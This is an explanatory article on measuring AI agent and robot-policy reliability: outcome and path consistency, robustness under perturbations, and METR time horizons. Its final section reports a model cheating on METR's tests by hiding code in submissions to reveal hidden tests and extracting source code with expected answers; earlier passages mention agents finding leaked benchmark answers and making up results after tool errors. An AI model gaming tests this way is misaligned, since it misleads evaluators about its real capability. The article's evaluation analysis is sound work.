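Rabanser and colleagues took the tasks from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA questions require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench, they used 26 of the 50 airline tasks, leaving out the 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

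Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could. At this setting a model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so the remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding in the hardware and the load on the provider's servers. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so they ran with their defaults. The researchers acknowledge that agents may be less consistent at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy. Another possible source of variation in τ-bench is the model that plays the customer, which may word its messages differently each time.

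Some agents could also access the answers to GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website for the study, describes three leaks that the team fixed before the final version. The answer was in a file the agent could open, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and websites hosted copies of the answers. If an agent could not solve a task but looked up the answer in two of five trials, it would have seemed to solve the task inconsistently.

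#### The same result

Outcome consistency concerns whether an agent gets the same result each time. If p̂ is the share of an agent's trials at a task that succeed, the score for that task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. With five trials, five successes or five failures score 1, four of one kind and one of the other score 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04.

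An earlier version of the formula effectively gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so a four-to-one split scored no better than a three-to-two split. A correction for small samples pushed the score for any mixed result below zero, and the formula then rounded it up to 0. Four readers noticed the error, and the team replaced the formula.

The new formula has a bias of its own. On its scale, 0 stands for an even split between success and failure, so an agent whose result depends on a coin flip ought to score 0. But five flips can't split evenly, and sometimes all five land the same way. The expected score is

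(2/32 × 1) + (10/32 × 0.36) + (20/32 × 0.04) = 0.2

The score expected from chance alone is one divided by the number of trials, which is 0.33 for three trials and 0.2 for five. The Princeton University team defends the formula as a description of the runs it observed. That is reasonable, but it means that scores from studies with different numbers of trials are not comparable, and that a score of 0.2 from five trials can reflect pure chance. With five trials, subtracting 1 from five times the score and dividing by 4 removes the bias on average.

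#### The same path and the same cost

Two trials can reach the same result in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues compare the actions in every pair of trials at a task and calculate two scores. Distribution consistency compares the proportions of each type of action in the two trials. It equals 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them, which, with base-2 logarithms, ranges from 0 when the proportions match to 1 when the trials have no action types in common. Sequence consistency also depends on the order of the actions. It equals 1 minus the normalized edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer list.

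Suppose the refund agent identifies the customer, fetches the order, looks up a product and requests the return. In a second trial it looks up the product before fetching the order. Both trials contain the same actions in the same proportions, so distribution consistency is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means replacing two of the four actions, so sequence consistency is 0.5. In a third trial the agent follows the original sequence but looks up the product twice. Compared with the first trial, distribution consistency is 0.98 and sequence consistency is 0.8.

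These scores treat all actions alike, although a repeated lookup matters less than a refund sent too early. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) propose giving more weight to differences near the end of a trial, arguing that agents often explore at the start and should have settled on a plan by the end. But the τ-bench trial described earlier failed because the agent exchanged the keyboard before dealing with the thermostat. Weighting actions by whether they change the database would catch that error more directly than weighting them by position.

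Raj and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether an agent's outputs are perfectly consistent. A single mismatch is enough to show that they are not. A buyer is more likely to need an estimate of how often mismatches happen.

Resource consistency measures how similar the cost, time and number of calls are across successful trials. For each resource, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation by the mean, then average the results and convert the average v to a score of e^(−v). If four trials cost 10 cents each and a fifth costs 60 cents, the mean and the standard deviation are both 20 cents, so for cost alone v is 1 and the score is 0.37. A company that budgets 10 cents per request because that is the usual cost would spend twice its budget.

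### What the study found

Outcome consistency on the leaderboard ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. These scores are easier to interpret when converted into the chance that two trials of the same task give different results. With five trials, that chance is 0.625 × (1 − score), or about 8% for the most consistent agent and about 28% for the least consistent. Astra's 18% on ShellBench lies between them, although the tasks are too different for a ranking.

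Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency is low across all models and that newer models do not reliably improve it on both benchmarks. They also find that smaller models often match or beat larger ones on consistency. They suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more from trial to trial. For outcomes, there is also the simpler explanation that weak models fail the same tasks every time. The least accurate of the 15 agents succeeded in only 16.7% of its trials but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency score, 0.80.

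The researchers also describe a "what but not when" pattern, in which agents choose similar actions each time but vary the order. Their evidence is that distribution consistency is higher than sequence consistency, as it is for all 15 agents on the leaderboard. But the formulas guarantee that the distribution score is never lower than the sequence score, because any difference in the proportions of actions lowers the sequence score at least as much. The refund agent's extra lookup, for example, produced a gap of 0.18 between the two scores without any change of order. To show that agents vary the order, an evaluator would have to compare trials that contain exactly the same actions.

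On GAIA, which sorts its questions into three levels of difficulty, outcome consistency tended to rise or fall steadily from the easiest level to the hardest, depending on the model. One would expect an agent to be least consistent on tasks of medium difficulty, since it would always solve the easy ones and never the hard ones. For most models, costs were less predictable on harder questions. Gemini models and many Claude models also took many more actions on these questions.

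Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks raised accuracy for all models but did not reliably improve consistency. This makes sense because models tend to fail a task consistently when its answer key is wrong.

### The overall score

The study combines its measures into one number:

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Predictability measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and robustness measures how well its success rate holds up when conditions change. The consistency term is itself the average of the outcome, path and resource scores, so outcome consistency makes up one ninth of the total. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the total because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

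Accuracy is not part of the formula either, so the agent that fails five tasks in six still scores 0.69 overall, with 0.72 for consistency, 0.43 for predictability and 0.92 for robustness. The best agent scores 0.87. Accuracy on the same leaderboard ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%.

This matters for the study's main claim, that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. If an agent that fails nearly every task scores 0.69, the overall score has little room to rise, so part of its slow growth comes from how it is calculated. The claim is better supported for individual measures. Rabanser and colleagues advise users to look at the measures that matter for their application instead of relying on the overall score.

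### A test with everyday questions

An agent's trial involves many steps, and repeated trials can diverge at any of them. Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, instead requires a single answer to each prompt. Its 544 elementary prompts consist of text and images and cover 20 basic abilities. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The benchmark is meant to test whether a model gets such questions right every time, including when the wording or picture changes slightly.

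Google DeepMind announced the benchmark on 24 November 2026, according to LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), an Italian news report. Google states in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that leading models have made significant progress on it in six months, but gives no scores there.

None of the benchmark's questions requires a model to change a database or move an object, so a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model can act reliably. A poor score would be more useful, because a model that misreads a simple sign one time in ten may make the same mistake when an agent relies on it to read a screenshot or a label. Google has also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. This will keep the benchmark difficult, but models will score lower on these questions than on the everyday questions people normally ask.

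### Would a capable enough model make these measures redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency should be measured separately even as models improve. Accuracy guarantees perfect consistency only when a model always succeeds, and they say current models are far from that point on realistic tasks and will probably remain so, because researchers keep building harder benchmarks. Until models reach it, two with the same accuracy can differ in consistency as much as Agents A and B do.

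Their own leaderboard gives the objection some support. The four most accurate agents, with success rates of 74.6% to 80.0%, also have the four highest outcome consistency scores. This link should get stronger as accuracy rises, because an agent with an average success rate of m can't have an outcome score below (2m − 1)² on the same set of trials. That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, which leaves plenty of room for agents to differ, but it rises to 0.96 at 99%, where the score adds almost nothing to the success rate.

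pass^k remains informative for longer if k is large. Suppose two agents each succeed in 99% of trials, and a company will run every task 100 times. If the first agent has a 1% chance of failure at each task, it will get through all 100 repetitions of a given task only 37% of the time. If the second always fails at one task in 100 and never at the others, it will get through all the repetitions of 99% of the tasks. Whether capability makes consistency redundant therefore depends on how often the system will repeat the work. A person who asks for one restaurant recommendation can ignore the difference between these agents, but a payments company can't.

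### When variation is useful

A second objection is that identical behaviour isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, whereas an agent in an automated software pipeline should treat identical inputs identically. They also accept that an agent that tries different paths may find a more efficient one or get around an unexpected obstacle. They respond that users can change the weights in the score or leave out measures that don't suit their purpose. This makes the measures more useful to each user, but users who choose different weights can no longer compare their overall scores.

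Consistency matters much more in an agent's outcomes than in the steps it takes to reach them. If an airline's agent approves a refund for one customer and refuses it for another in the same circumstances, the airline may face complaints or legal trouble. Few customers would care whether the agent looked up the fare or the booking first, though an auditor might, because varied steps are harder to check.

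One advantage of inconsistent outcomes is that repetition can correct them. If someone can reliably recognize a good result, three attempts raise Agent B from 80% to 99.2%, while Agent A stays at 80%. If nobody can, taking the majority answer from three attempts raises Agent B to 89.6%, provided each task has only one right answer and one wrong one. Although Rabanser and colleagues prefer systems like Agent A, a team with a good automatic check and no time for engineering might reasonably choose Agent B.

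On ShellBench, allowing Astra up to three attempts per task, with a perfect check after each, would raise its success rate from 62.5% to 75.1%. Koc and colleagues estimate that an average attempt with Astra costs $1.10 in tokens. Because most tasks would need only one attempt, the average cost would rise to about $1.83 per task, excluding the cost of checking. Real checks make mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

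Retrying also works only if a failed attempt does no harm. A coding agent can discard a program that fails its tests, but a refund agent that pays the wrong customer can't undo that payment by trying again.

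## Robustness to changed conditions

Repeated trials show how much a system's results vary when the task stays the same, but conditions change after deployment. A customer may word a request differently, a software update may rename a field in the shop's order records, or a cleaner may knock the camera above the table. Evaluators imitate such events with perturbations, deliberate changes to a task's conditions that should not change the correct result. They measure robustness by comparing the success rate under perturbation with the baseline, the success rate without it.

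### Measures and their flaws

The simplest measure is the number of percentage points lost. Another is the ratio of the two rates, and Rabanser and colleagues use a version that can't exceed 1:

robustness = min(perturbed success rate / baseline success rate, 1)

An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% and one whose accuracy falls from 40% to 36% both have a robustness ratio of 0.9. But the first agent's failure rate almost doubles, from 10% to 19%, while the second's rises only from 60% to 64%. The ratio also makes systems with low initial accuracy look better than they are, such as the Princeton study's least accurate agent, which scored 0.92 for robustness.

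Ranking systems by the ratio of perturbed to baseline success can even put the worse system first. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven robot policies on simulated tabletop tasks. AVA-VLA succeeded in 95.0% of trials at baseline and 49.7% under perturbation, compared with 92.5% and 48.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. AVA-VLA did slightly better in both conditions, yet its ratio is slightly lower (52.3% against 52.6%). Readers can see this because the paper reports both success rates as well as the points lost and the ratio.

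Capping the ratio of perturbed to unperturbed success rates at 1 biases the score downward. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time with or without a perturbation, and an evaluator runs 100 trials in each condition. By chance, the perturbed rate will be higher in about half of such evaluations and lower in about half. These errors would roughly cancel without the cap, but the cap reduces every ratio above 1 to 1 and leaves the lower ones unchanged. The average score is therefore about 0.97, so the agent appears to lose 3% even though the perturbation has no effect. Averaging several capped ratios doesn't remove the bias, since each is biased in the same direction, but running more trials reduces it. With 10,000 trials in each condition, the average score would be 0.997.

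An evaluator who tests many perturbations also has to decide whether to report the average result, the worst result, or a separate result for each kind of change. Over the 22 perturbations in LIBERO-MOR, OpenVLA-OFT kept 52.6% of its baseline success on average, but only 0.4% in the worst case, when the instruction contained distracting text. Separate results are the most useful to a buyer, who may know that some of the changes will never happen in their building.

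Worst-case figures need particular care because luck affects them more. If a policy has a true success rate of 80% under each of 22 perturbations, and an evaluator runs 50 trials of each, the lowest of the 22 measured rates will be about 69% on average. Adding more perturbations with the same true success rate would lower it further.

### Faults, new interfaces and rewordings

For agents that use tools, Rabanser and colleagues separately varied whether the tools worked, how the tools presented data, and how the user worded the task.

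Fault injection means making tools fail on purpose. The study injected connection, login and tool-calling errors with a probability of 0.2. One example in the study is a research assistant whose search tool returns a "service unavailable" error. A robust agent tries again or uses another search engine, and mentions in its report that one source was missing. A brittle agent takes the error to mean that there are no results, or makes up results.

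To test changed interfaces, the researchers altered names and formats in the tools. A flight database might switch the order of the carrier and the departure time, or write a date as "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15". To test rewording, they used GPT-4o to write five versions of each task with the same meaning. An agent that can act on "cancel my subscription" should also be able to act on "end my plan".

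Most models scored near the maximum when they faced faults or changed interfaces. Their scores varied widely when instructions were reworded, though the newest models generally did somewhat better. Rabanser and colleagues find this contrast counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems like a more serious problem than a reworded instruction.

This may be partly because temporary faults are easy to get around. If each call has an independent 20% chance of failing, an agent that makes four calls will meet at least one fault in 59% of trials. But if it retries each failed call up to twice, all four will succeed 97% of the time. A login that stays broken would be harder to get around. So would a tool that returns last week's price without an error, because nothing would prompt the agent to try again.

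When models do worse on reworded requests, some of the loss may come from the rewording itself. A question in the GAIA benchmark can depend on one exact qualifier, and a paraphrase that drops it changes the task. Evaluators can check for this by having people answer the reworded questions.

Unlike consistency, robustness generally improved with model size. It had no systematic relation to the difficulty of the GAIA questions. The researchers warn that their perturbations cover only some of the changes agents face in practice. Near-perfect scores on the fault and interface tests may therefore reflect how mild those tests were more than how well the agents would handle a real migration to a new database.

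### How far robot policies fall

Much of the evidence on robots comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove. Many policies succeed in more than 90% of its trials. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (*LIBERO-PRO*, 2025) point out that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as the training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and a person can hardly see the difference. A policy can therefore score well by repeating movements it has memorized.

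Researchers tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 trials per task. When they moved the objects, success rates fell from above 90% to almost zero, except that π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of trials on one of the four task sets, where the other two policies scored 0%. In one task, the arm had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Videos show that when the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stood.

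*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven factors over 10,030 simulated tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for π0 and a version of OpenVLA-OFT, which score 94.2% and 97.6% on the original LIBERO. The third column shows the same version of OpenVLA-OFT after further training on perturbed tasks. The last column shows MCF-Proto, a newer policy from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

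| What changes | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, retrained | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 69.7 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 66.0 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 82.1 |
| Wording | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 98.3 |
| Background texture | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 84.0 |

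Moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose reduces performance the most because it changes the geometry of the task. After the camera moves, a cup in the same place appears in a different part of the image. If the arm starts from a different pose, it needs a different movement to reach the same cup. MCF-Proto describes movements relative to a local frame of reference that depends on the policy's observations, instead of one fixed to the room. Its designers attribute its gains on these two factors to the local frame.

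A wrist camera also helps, because LIBERO-Plus moves only the outside camera. When that camera was moved, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded in 56.4% of trials, while the matching version without one succeeded in 10.4%. The wrist camera may also explain the good results under changed lighting. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outside view with a black image, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. When they blacked out both views, success fell to nearly zero.

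The layout row combines adding irrelevant objects to the table with moving the target object. For several policies, the added objects made only a marginal difference, whereas moving the target caused a large drop in performance. The score of about 70% for "object layout" is therefore a poor measure of robustness to either change.

Retraining on perturbed tasks raised OpenVLA-OFT's total score from 67.9% to 79.5%, but the training examples came from the same automated process as the test tasks. This prepares the model well for a known problem, such as a camera that staff often knock, but makes the score weaker evidence about unforeseen changes. Less direct methods may not help. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent improvement from randomly hiding camera views and joint readings during training.

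Other recent methods also make policies more robust to some changes but leave them weak against others. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports much less sensitivity to visual changes after training only on the original LIBERO, but changes in wording and starting pose still cause problems. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares policies with and without a design called JAM on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. With one underlying model, only the JAM policy succeeded on 71 of the tasks with a moved camera, and only the baseline policy succeeded on 9. With another model, the counts were 31 and 28, so JAM barely changed the total number of successes on these tasks.

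LIBERO-MOR, from November 2026, extends the tests to what happens between the policy and the motors. It covers 22 perturbations at three strengths, in 93,800 trials. The seven policies succeeded in 79.0% to 97.0% of trials at baseline and 39.7% to 62.7% under perturbation, with π0.5 best in both conditions. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, cutting success to 33% of its baseline rate on average. Delaying the arm's commands cut it to 48% of baseline, and dropping some of them cut it to 70%.

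Robustness depends on the strength of a perturbation as well as its type. The policy π0.5 kept 67.0% of its baseline success under mild motion blur, 35.6% under medium blur, and 0.5% under strong blur. Another policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three strengths. On a benchmark with only mild blur, the two would have looked about equally robust.

### Policies that ignore the instruction

OpenVLA-OFT achieved 81% success under changed wording, but Fei and colleagues doubted that the policy understood the new sentences. When they gave it no instruction at all, its success rate hardly changed on the ten tasks that test different objects and dropped significantly only on the ten longest tasks. They then kept the scene the same and asked for a different object, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually carried out the original task. Zhou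 and colleagues got similar results when they replaced an instruction with random letters.

A policy that ignores its instructions will do equally well however someone words them, as long as the scene shows what to do. A robustness test can't distinguish this from understanding, because none of its perturbations change the right result. Evaluators also need trials in which a new instruction changes the right result while the scene stays the same. For example, a table-clearing arm should do the same thing when told to "bin the rubbish" or "throw the trash away", but something else when told to leave the trash and take only the dishes.

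Distracting text can disrupt a policy even when the policy seems to ignore it. In LIBERO-MOR, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA lost nearly all of their success with even the mildest distraction, while the other five policies kept about 60% to 73%. OpenVLA-OFT did far better with ordinary paraphrases, at around 65%.

### Several changes at once

Most of these tests change one condition at a time, which makes it possible to identify the cause of a failure. But in a real setting such as a canteen, the light, the camera and the table layout may all be different on the same evening.

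Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of perturbations, running 2,000 trials for each combination. They compared its success rate with the rate expected if the two perturbations had independent effects. For example, suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time at baseline and 72% of the time with either a moved camera or a new starting pose. Each change alone reduces success to 80% of the baseline, so with both changes the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 57.6%. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than such predictions.

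In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that the losses from separate changes roughly added up on a physical arm. This is compatible with the finding that combined changes do extra damage. In the example, each change lowers success by 18 points, so subtracting both losses from 90% gives 54%, which is also below the 57.6% obtained by multiplying the ratios from single-factor tests. Under either finding, multiplying those ratios would overestimate success when conditions change together.

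### Physical tests with few trials

Physical tests of changed conditions require someone to rearrange the scene, whereas changing the light in a simulator takes a line of code. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps physical testing manageable by using a small robot arm inside a photographer's light box, a setup that costs about $1,050 in total. Each policy learns ten tasks from 50 demonstrations of each. It then gets 50 trials under the training conditions, five per task, and 40 under changed conditions, five for each of eight tasks.

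The published averages compare ten tasks with eight. Counting only the eight tasks that appear in both sets makes little difference:

| Policy | Inside, 10 tasks | Inside, same 8 tasks | Outside, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 27 of 50 (54%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| π0 | 17 of 50 (34%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| SmolVLA | 13 of 50 (26%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

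SmolVLA, a smaller policy, did better outside its training conditions than inside them. Its uncapped ratio on the eight tasks is 1.2, which a capped measure would record as 1. The difference is only two trials, so it is probably due to luck. Even π0.5's 20-point fall has a margin of error of about 21 points if we treat the two sets of trials as independent.

The eight tasks also mix two kinds of change. Five use objects with new colours or shapes, or a different number of blocks. On these, the three policies together succeeded in 36 of 75 trials inside the training conditions and 34 of 75 outside. The other three tasks ask for a new number of repetitions, such as pressing a button twice after training on one and three presses. On these, successes fell from 10 of 45 trials to 4 of 45. Huang and colleagues saw policies lose count and keep shaking a pepper pot instead of putting it down. Two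 presses are a different result from one or three, so these three tasks test performance on a new task rather than robustness in the sense used here.

VLA-REPLICA's light box keeps the lighting constant, which makes the tests repeatable but means they can't be used to measure how a policy copes with changes in light, such as sun from a window. Someone with no experience of the benchmark built a second copy elsewhere. On five of the familiar tasks, four policies scored 48% on the copy and 49% on the original. On three of the outside tasks, they scored 50% on the copy and 55% on the original. These results are reassuring, given that the shirt-folding policy stopped working when its laboratory was reorganized, but the copy deliberately reproduced the original's camera angles and lighting.

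### Choosing the most informative conditions

Even a few factors produce more combinations than most laboratories can test. Liao and colleagues tested a version of π0 trained for three tasks and scored its progress through each task. They varied the position of an object over a grid of 121 points, with three table heights and three camera positions. Testing every combination that the arm could reach on all three tasks took 2,331 trials, or roughly 39 hours at about a minute each.

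They then used the recorded results to find out how many trials an evaluator could have skipped. The procedure starts with 30 randomly chosen conditions and fits a statistical model that predicts the score in every other condition, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The evaluator runs the condition that should be most informative, adds the result and refits the model. In the version that worked best overall, the model consists of several neural networks trained on the same results. A condition is informative if each network makes a confident prediction but their predictions differ.

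With a limit of 100 trials, this active selection typically matched the best accuracy of random selection with 20 to 40 fewer trials. At a minute per trial, this saves 20 to 40 minutes per task, so the method is more useful when a trial takes ten minutes or breaks things. The method also doesn't account for the work of changing a condition, although raising a table takes longer than moving a block. Because the selected conditions are not a random sample, the evaluator has to report the model's predictions over all conditions rather than the average of the trials.

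Active selection also assumes that one trial per condition is enough. Liao and colleagues observed that their policy behaved much the same when they repeated a condition. If a policy often succeeds on one trial and fails on another from the same starting condition, some trials would have to repeat conditions instead of testing new ones.

Across the full set of trials, object position had the largest effect on the score, followed by camera position and then table height. But the researchers moved the object about 6 inches from its position in training, the camera about 2.5 feet and the table one inch. They point out that someone who moved the object only slightly could conclude that its position doesn't matter.

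### Who decides what changes

That warning applies to every test in this section. The tester chooses which factors to change, how far to change them and how much each one counts, and these choices can determine the result. In LIBERO-MOR, changes to the surroundings appear to be the least harmful kind, with policies keeping 74% of their baseline success on average. But this category includes only two changes, irrelevant objects and altered object motion. Neither tests a new position for the target object, which reduced policies' success almost to zero in LIBERO-PRO.

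The overall score also depends on how the perturbations are weighted. Ten of LIBERO-MOR's 22 perturbations affect the camera images, and all 22 count equally. A policy called UniVLA keeps 39.5% of its baseline success under the image perturbations and about 59% under the rest, which gives it an overall score of 50.2%. If the image perturbations counted for a fifth of the total instead of ten parts in 22, its score would be about 55%. That change of about five points is a third of the gap between the worst and best of the seven policies, which score 50.2% and 64.6%.

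One reply is to take the perturbations from records of use. Koc and colleagues chose ShellBench's tasks by grouping real requests, and evaluators could choose changed conditions in the same way. They would count how often each change occurs and how large it is, then test the system under changes of those sizes. The expected loss in deployment is then

loss = w₁(p₀ − p₁) + w₂(p₀ − p₂) + …

where p₀ is the baseline success rate, each other p is the success rate under one kind of change, and each w is the share of trials in which that change occurs.

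A common change in conditions can lower overall success more than a rare but more severe one. Suppose a canteen records that someone has knocked the camera in 1% of trials and that the lighting is unusual in 40%. If π0's success rate fell as much under each change as it does in LIBERO-Plus, the moved camera would lower overall success by 0.8 percentage points and the lighting by 3.7, even though a moved camera lowers success far more in the trials where it happens.

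The same reasoning applies to software. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that let evaluators set fault rates to match real conditions. If a shop's tools fail once in 1,000 calls and a refund takes four calls, only about 0.4% of refunds will meet a fault, so even an agent that gives up at every error would lose less than half a percentage point from its success rate. Their test rate of 0.2 helps show how an agent reacts to faults, since few trials at the real rate would contain one, but the result has to be weighted by the real rate to estimate reliability in deployment.

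None of the robustness tests described here draws its perturbations from such records, and doing so would still leave some choices to make. A shop's servers log tool errors automatically, but someone would have to work out from camera images how the light or the tables in a canteen had changed. Records can also be unrepresentative, because customers who have learned which phrases work will stop using the others. Because records describe the past, Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests regularly as databases, tools and documents change.

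Rare changes are the hardest to test for. A new system has no records, and even an old one may never have lost power in the middle of a task. Testers have to think of such events themselves and estimate how often they will happen.

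## Task length and time to failure

The longer a job lasts, the more chances there are for something to go wrong, even if conditions never change. If a job has n steps, the system gets each one right with probability p, and one failed step ruins the job, the calculation is the same as for pass^k, with steps in place of repeated trials:

P(the whole job succeeds) = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish 90% of ten-step jobs but only 37% of 100-step jobs. To finish 90% of the longer jobs, it would need to get 99.9% of its steps right.

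### When the system can repair its errors

This multiplication is correct only if no error can be fixed. The table-clearing arm described earlier goes through about 375 rounds of observation and action in a five-minute trial. If each round had a 1% chance of an error that ruined the trial, the arm would succeed about 2% of the time. But after a missed grasp, the cup is usually still on the table and visible in the next images, so the arm can try again.

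Let d be the probability that the system notices an error and r the probability that it then repairs it. A step now ends well with probability

p + (1 − p)dr

If an agent that gets 99% of steps right also notices and repairs 90% of its errors, its per-step success rate rises to 99.9%, and its success rate on 100-step jobs rises from 37% to 90%. An agent that makes more errors can even complete more jobs than one that makes fewer, if it repairs enough of them. An agent that gets 97% of steps right and repairs 95% of its errors finishes 86% of 100-step jobs, while one that gets 99.5% right and repairs none finishes 61%.

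Some errors cannot be undone, however quickly the system detects them. The refund agent that used an order's only exchange on a keyboard could not then exchange the thermostat. Errors can also affect later steps. If an agent copies the wrong order number at step three, every later step may be useless even if the agent performs it correctly.

### Hazard rate and mean time between failures

Steps are hard to count in continuous work, so engineers count time. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of work, given no failure so far. With a constant hazard rate λ, the probability of getting through a time t without failing is

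S(t) = e^(−λt)

Mean time between failures is the total time in operation divided by the number of failures. An arm that fails four times in 200 hours has a mean of 50 hours. If its hazard rate λ is constant at 1/50 per hour, the arm has an 85% chance of completing an eight-hour shift without a failure. It has only a 37% chance of running for 50 hours without one, so the mean is not a guaranteed failure-free period.

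The mean also doesn't show when the failures happened. If all four came within minutes of switching the arm on, someone could watch it during startup. If they came late in the day as the motors heated up, the arm would need breaks.

### How METR fits a time horizon

For software agents, the best-known measurements of success against task length are METR's time horizons. To find out how long a task takes a person, METR pays people to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or uses an expert's estimate where it has no reliable time. The agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. As METR (2026) sets out in a post on its modelling assumptions, it fits this curve to each model's results:

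P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, the 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. The 50% figure is very uncertain. METR's 95% interval is 5 to 66 hours, and the upper limit is hard to estimate because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR excluded tasks whose text is public, the 50% estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of tasks at which this model excels.

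The times humans take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. According to METR (2026), the suite has 228 tasks, and only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more have measured human times.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so a series of short jobs does not count as a long task. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

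A manager also can't hand over every task shorter than a model's time horizon. METR (2026) notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than the colleague who normally does the job. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR (2026) also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In METR's 2025 comparison, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning.

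The time a task takes a human doesn't always predict how hard it is for a model. METR found that a video's length barely predicts how hard a question about it is, probably because a longer video does not add steps to the answer. The relation is uneven even within METR's own task suite. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

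In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR acknowledging that very few tasks in its suite are "punishing". An agent that can undo its mistakes in these tests may do much worse on equally long work where it can't undo them.

### The latest values

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the strongest models fail too few tasks for METR to estimate the task length at which their success rate falls.

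In November, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The main result, which Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) attributes to The Information, is that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

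How evaluators score cheating can change a model's estimated time horizon more than any choice of the curve they fit. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. Cheating means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

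| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

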